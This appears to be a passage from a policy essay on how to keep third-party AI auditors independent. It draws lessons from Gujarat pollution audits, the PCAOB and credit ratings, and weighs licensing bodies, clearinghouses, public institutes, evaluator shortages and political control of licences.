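The cleaner air and water also depended on a powerful regulator, which most AI evaluators lack. In the year before the trial, the regulator had water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10% of the plants. Gujarat kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which may explain why they cleaned up most. More honest AI audits would inform the public, but they might change companies' behaviour much less if nobody could act on the findings.

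### Financial auditing after Enron

American financial auditing shows how a public board can oversee private auditors while companies still choose which ones to hire. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other services, so it risked losing a lot of income if it audited Enron strictly.

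Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board is a private non-profit, but it decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises the board and approves its budget. Public companies and brokers pay for the board through compulsory fees. The Act also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, so that an evaluator could not sell a company advice on fixing the flaws it had found.

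Under the reform, a committee of independent directors, rather than management, chooses the company's auditor, but the company still pays. The reform did not give the board power to assign auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

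The PCAOB's inspectors check the quality of a selection of audits, whereas Gujarat's regulator treated its review of audit reports mostly as a formality. But inspections lose much of their value if auditors know which files the board will check. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of planned PCAOB inspections to improve their files in advance. Some of the people involved had moved to KPMG from the board. An AI board would face the same danger, since its inspectors would have valuable skills and few possible employers.

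Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could set standards, subject to final government approval, and revoke accreditation. They also suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

### Private organisations with a government licence

Many current American proposals involve independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues say an IVO's finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use. They describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts", and say regulators, courts, insurers or buyers can act on them.

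Several states have begun with voluntary schemes. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets organisations become recognised independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they show that they have the expertise, independence and methods to evaluate AI. Companies don't have to hire one. Connecticut plans to approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and a company that passes an assessment can use it as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This encourages companies to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient assessor.

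The draft Great American AI Act would go further by giving CAISI the power to license and oversee IVOs. The licensed IVOs would audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. According to Transformer, a company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This suggests that the company would still choose the auditor.

The draft gives findings legal force in another way. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that an IVO would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. The attorneys general could then ask a court for an order or penalties. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, calls this "real accountability paired with due process". This duty to act would be much stronger than those in current state laws, but a company would also have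 more to lose from its choice of auditor.

The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. An IVO could then publish a harsh report without fearing an expensive lawsuit from the company. But people harmed by a model could not sue an IVO that had approved it carelessly, so keeping IVOs honest would depend more on the licensing body's inspections.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a separate bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would also require twice-yearly assessments by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.

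Anthropic has proposed a much lighter approach in a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Kalkar and colleagues describe the threshold as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

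Without a licence requirement, existing evaluators could start at once, and a hostile administration could not exclude them by refusing their applications. But a company that chose its own evaluator could then hire a weak one. Compulsory registration would be a compromise. California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which at least lets the public see who does this work.

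The Gujarat trial shows the risk of relying on licences alone. Under the old system, auditors had to be certified, faced limits on repeat work and could be expelled, but they still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the pollution limit. Government approval did not make credit ratings reliable either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid approved agencies to rate their investments and could go to another agency if the first did not give a top rating. Investors relied on ratings that hid much of the risk.

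### A neutral clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists wants to take the choice of auditor away from the company being audited. In September 2026, it proposed a federal Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse that would oversee audit firms, accredit them against minimum standards, finance new entrants, and assign auditors to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

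This is the closest of the four designs to the Gujarat trial, but plants in the trial's new system could not choose their auditor, while an AI company could stay out of the clearinghouse. The companies most worried about an honest audit would have the strongest reason to stay out. Government buyers and insurers could make opting in worthwhile by asking for a clearinghouse audit, though a company that didn't need their business could still refuse.

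Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, like the fees that fund the PCAOB and those that drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. A fund administrator would invite licensed IVOs to submit a plan for each evaluation. A committee would rule out weak plans, then compare the costs of the rest. The company could object to an IVO because of a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement.

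The fund would pay for completed stages of work, such as collecting the data and delivering the final assessment. IVOs could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Another IVO could review a disputed finding, paid from a reserve that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. The design is careful, but the researchers acknowledge that many of the institutions it needs do not exist yet.

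A voluntary fund would be quicker to create than a mandatory one, but easier for companies to underfund. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on the company for more once it is spent. A similar fund for AI evaluators could protect them during one project but leave them worried about funding for the next.

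Who runs the fund also matters. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that independent management can reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has instead proposed a standards body funded by the frontier companies and modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. Companies would volunteer their AI models for testing up to 30 days before release. Another Tech Policy Press article objects that this puts the measurement "inside the institutions being measured". Industry funding need not have that result. Drug companies pay for reviews they don't control, although their fees are compulsory and the reviewer is a public agency.

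Insurers could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that insurers have a strong financial incentive to want accurate assessments, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because an insurer whose policy covers losses up to $1 billion pays the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. The researchers did not recommend a particular way to pay auditors because there was so little evidence, but they wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

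### A public institute with a right of access

A public institute doesn't need to win contracts, and if it had a legal right of access, a company could not punish it by withholding the next model. The EU's AI Office is closest to this design, while UK AISI and CAISI still need companies' consent. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a stronger American institute, called CAISI+, with separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research.

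A public institute can also work with secret information more easily than a private firm. But a legal right of access would not have prevented the White House from stopping CAISI's publications in 2026. If the institute were the only tester, nobody else could show what it had missed or what officials had made it leave out.

A public institute might be most useful as a check on private auditors. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that repeated auditors' pollution readings at industrial plants were never paid to audit those plants, so they had no business to lose. A public institute could do the same for AI by repeating a random sample of private tests, especially those involving national security. It should not also license the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a licensing body should not conduct evaluations, because it would then have to judge its own work or that of its competitors.

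### Are there enough evaluators?

Every design needs people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in outside safety tests of frontier AI together had only a few hundred full-time staff. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, also found a "substantial gap" between the demand for responsible-AI experts and the number available.

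An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that evaluation groups, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have the talent for independent evaluation, but that there is no system that requires and rewards it. Whether there are enough evaluators depends on how much work the law demands. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Twice-yearly studies of that size at six companies would take 324 person-weeks, or about seven people working full-time. Studying ten such questions at each company would take about 70 people, which is difficult but possible, at least for the largest developers.

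Checking every business that uses AI would be much harder than checking only frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues want independent verification organizations (IVOs) to serve these businesses too, because the same model may be harmless for drafting emails but risky for screening job applicants. Starting with frontier developers would leave many everyday harms unchecked for longer, but requiring audits everywhere at once would probably lead to poor audits.

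Rules that protect independence cause part of the shortage, because they can exclude an evaluator who recently left OpenAI even though that person may be one of the few able to assess its systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such people could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks while someone else leads the audit. For public testers, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory, which could compete with industry for staff more easily than an ordinary government office.

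### Standards before the science is ready

A licensing body has to decide what counts as a competent evaluation, and it could easily choose methods that soon become obsolete. Leading companies release a new model about every two months. If the law requires a particular test, evaluators may keep running it after it stops being informative, and developers may learn to pass it.

But waiting for settled science would leave companies in charge of the methods. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with what a licensing body can already check, such as evaluators' expertise, conflicts of interest and record-keeping. Specific test methods would become compulsory only after researchers had validated them. An IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

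Even without a settled test, a licensing body could look for suspicious patterns. In Gujarat, false reports clustered just below the legal limit. If one auditor's clients repeatedly scored just below a danger threshold and other auditors' clients did not, inspectors could check that auditor's work first.

### The cost to small companies

An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than a large one, so compulsory audits could protect the largest developers from new competitors. The Illinois law avoids much of this problem by covering only large developers. A clearinghouse could also charge smaller developers less, so that one with a risky model could afford an audit.

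Small evaluators need protection too. A licence that required a large compliance department would favour the big accounting firms, regardless of how much they knew about AI. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small IVO submit detailed test protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead. They would also reserve part of the common fund for training and new entrants.

### Political control of licences

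Whoever grants licences can exclude an evaluator for political reasons. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has funded much AI safety research. Some of this criticism raises a fair question about bias, because people from the same social circle may overlook the same problems. But an administration could also use the criticism as an excuse to refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings it disliked. The removal of CAISI's director in April 2026 makes this a realistic concern about the draft Great American AI Act.

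Making the licensing body a private non-profit doesn't fully protect it from political pressure. The PCAOB is a private non-profit, but in 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to remove its members at will, and in 2021 the SEC removed its chairman. The Federation of American Scientists warns that more recent Supreme Court decisions have further limited the independence of federal agencies. It sees this as a reason for agencies to supervise private auditors instead of doing the testing themselves, but the clearinghouse it proposes would also be a federal body, and so open to the same pressure.

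A fully private licensing body would be more independent of politicians. ABET, for example, is a private non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. But an AI equivalent might depend on the industry for money and experts, which would replace political pressure with industry pressure.

Some protections would help whichever body granted the licences. It could publish its criteria, give written reasons for each refusal and let evaluators appeal to a court. Compulsory industry fees would make its budget less dependent on annual decisions by politicians. The law could also recognise licences from more than one body, such as a federal board and a state agency, so that no single administration could shut an evaluator out. Companies would then have a reason to prefer auditors licensed by the most lenient body, but they could not choose them if a clearinghouse assigned the auditors.
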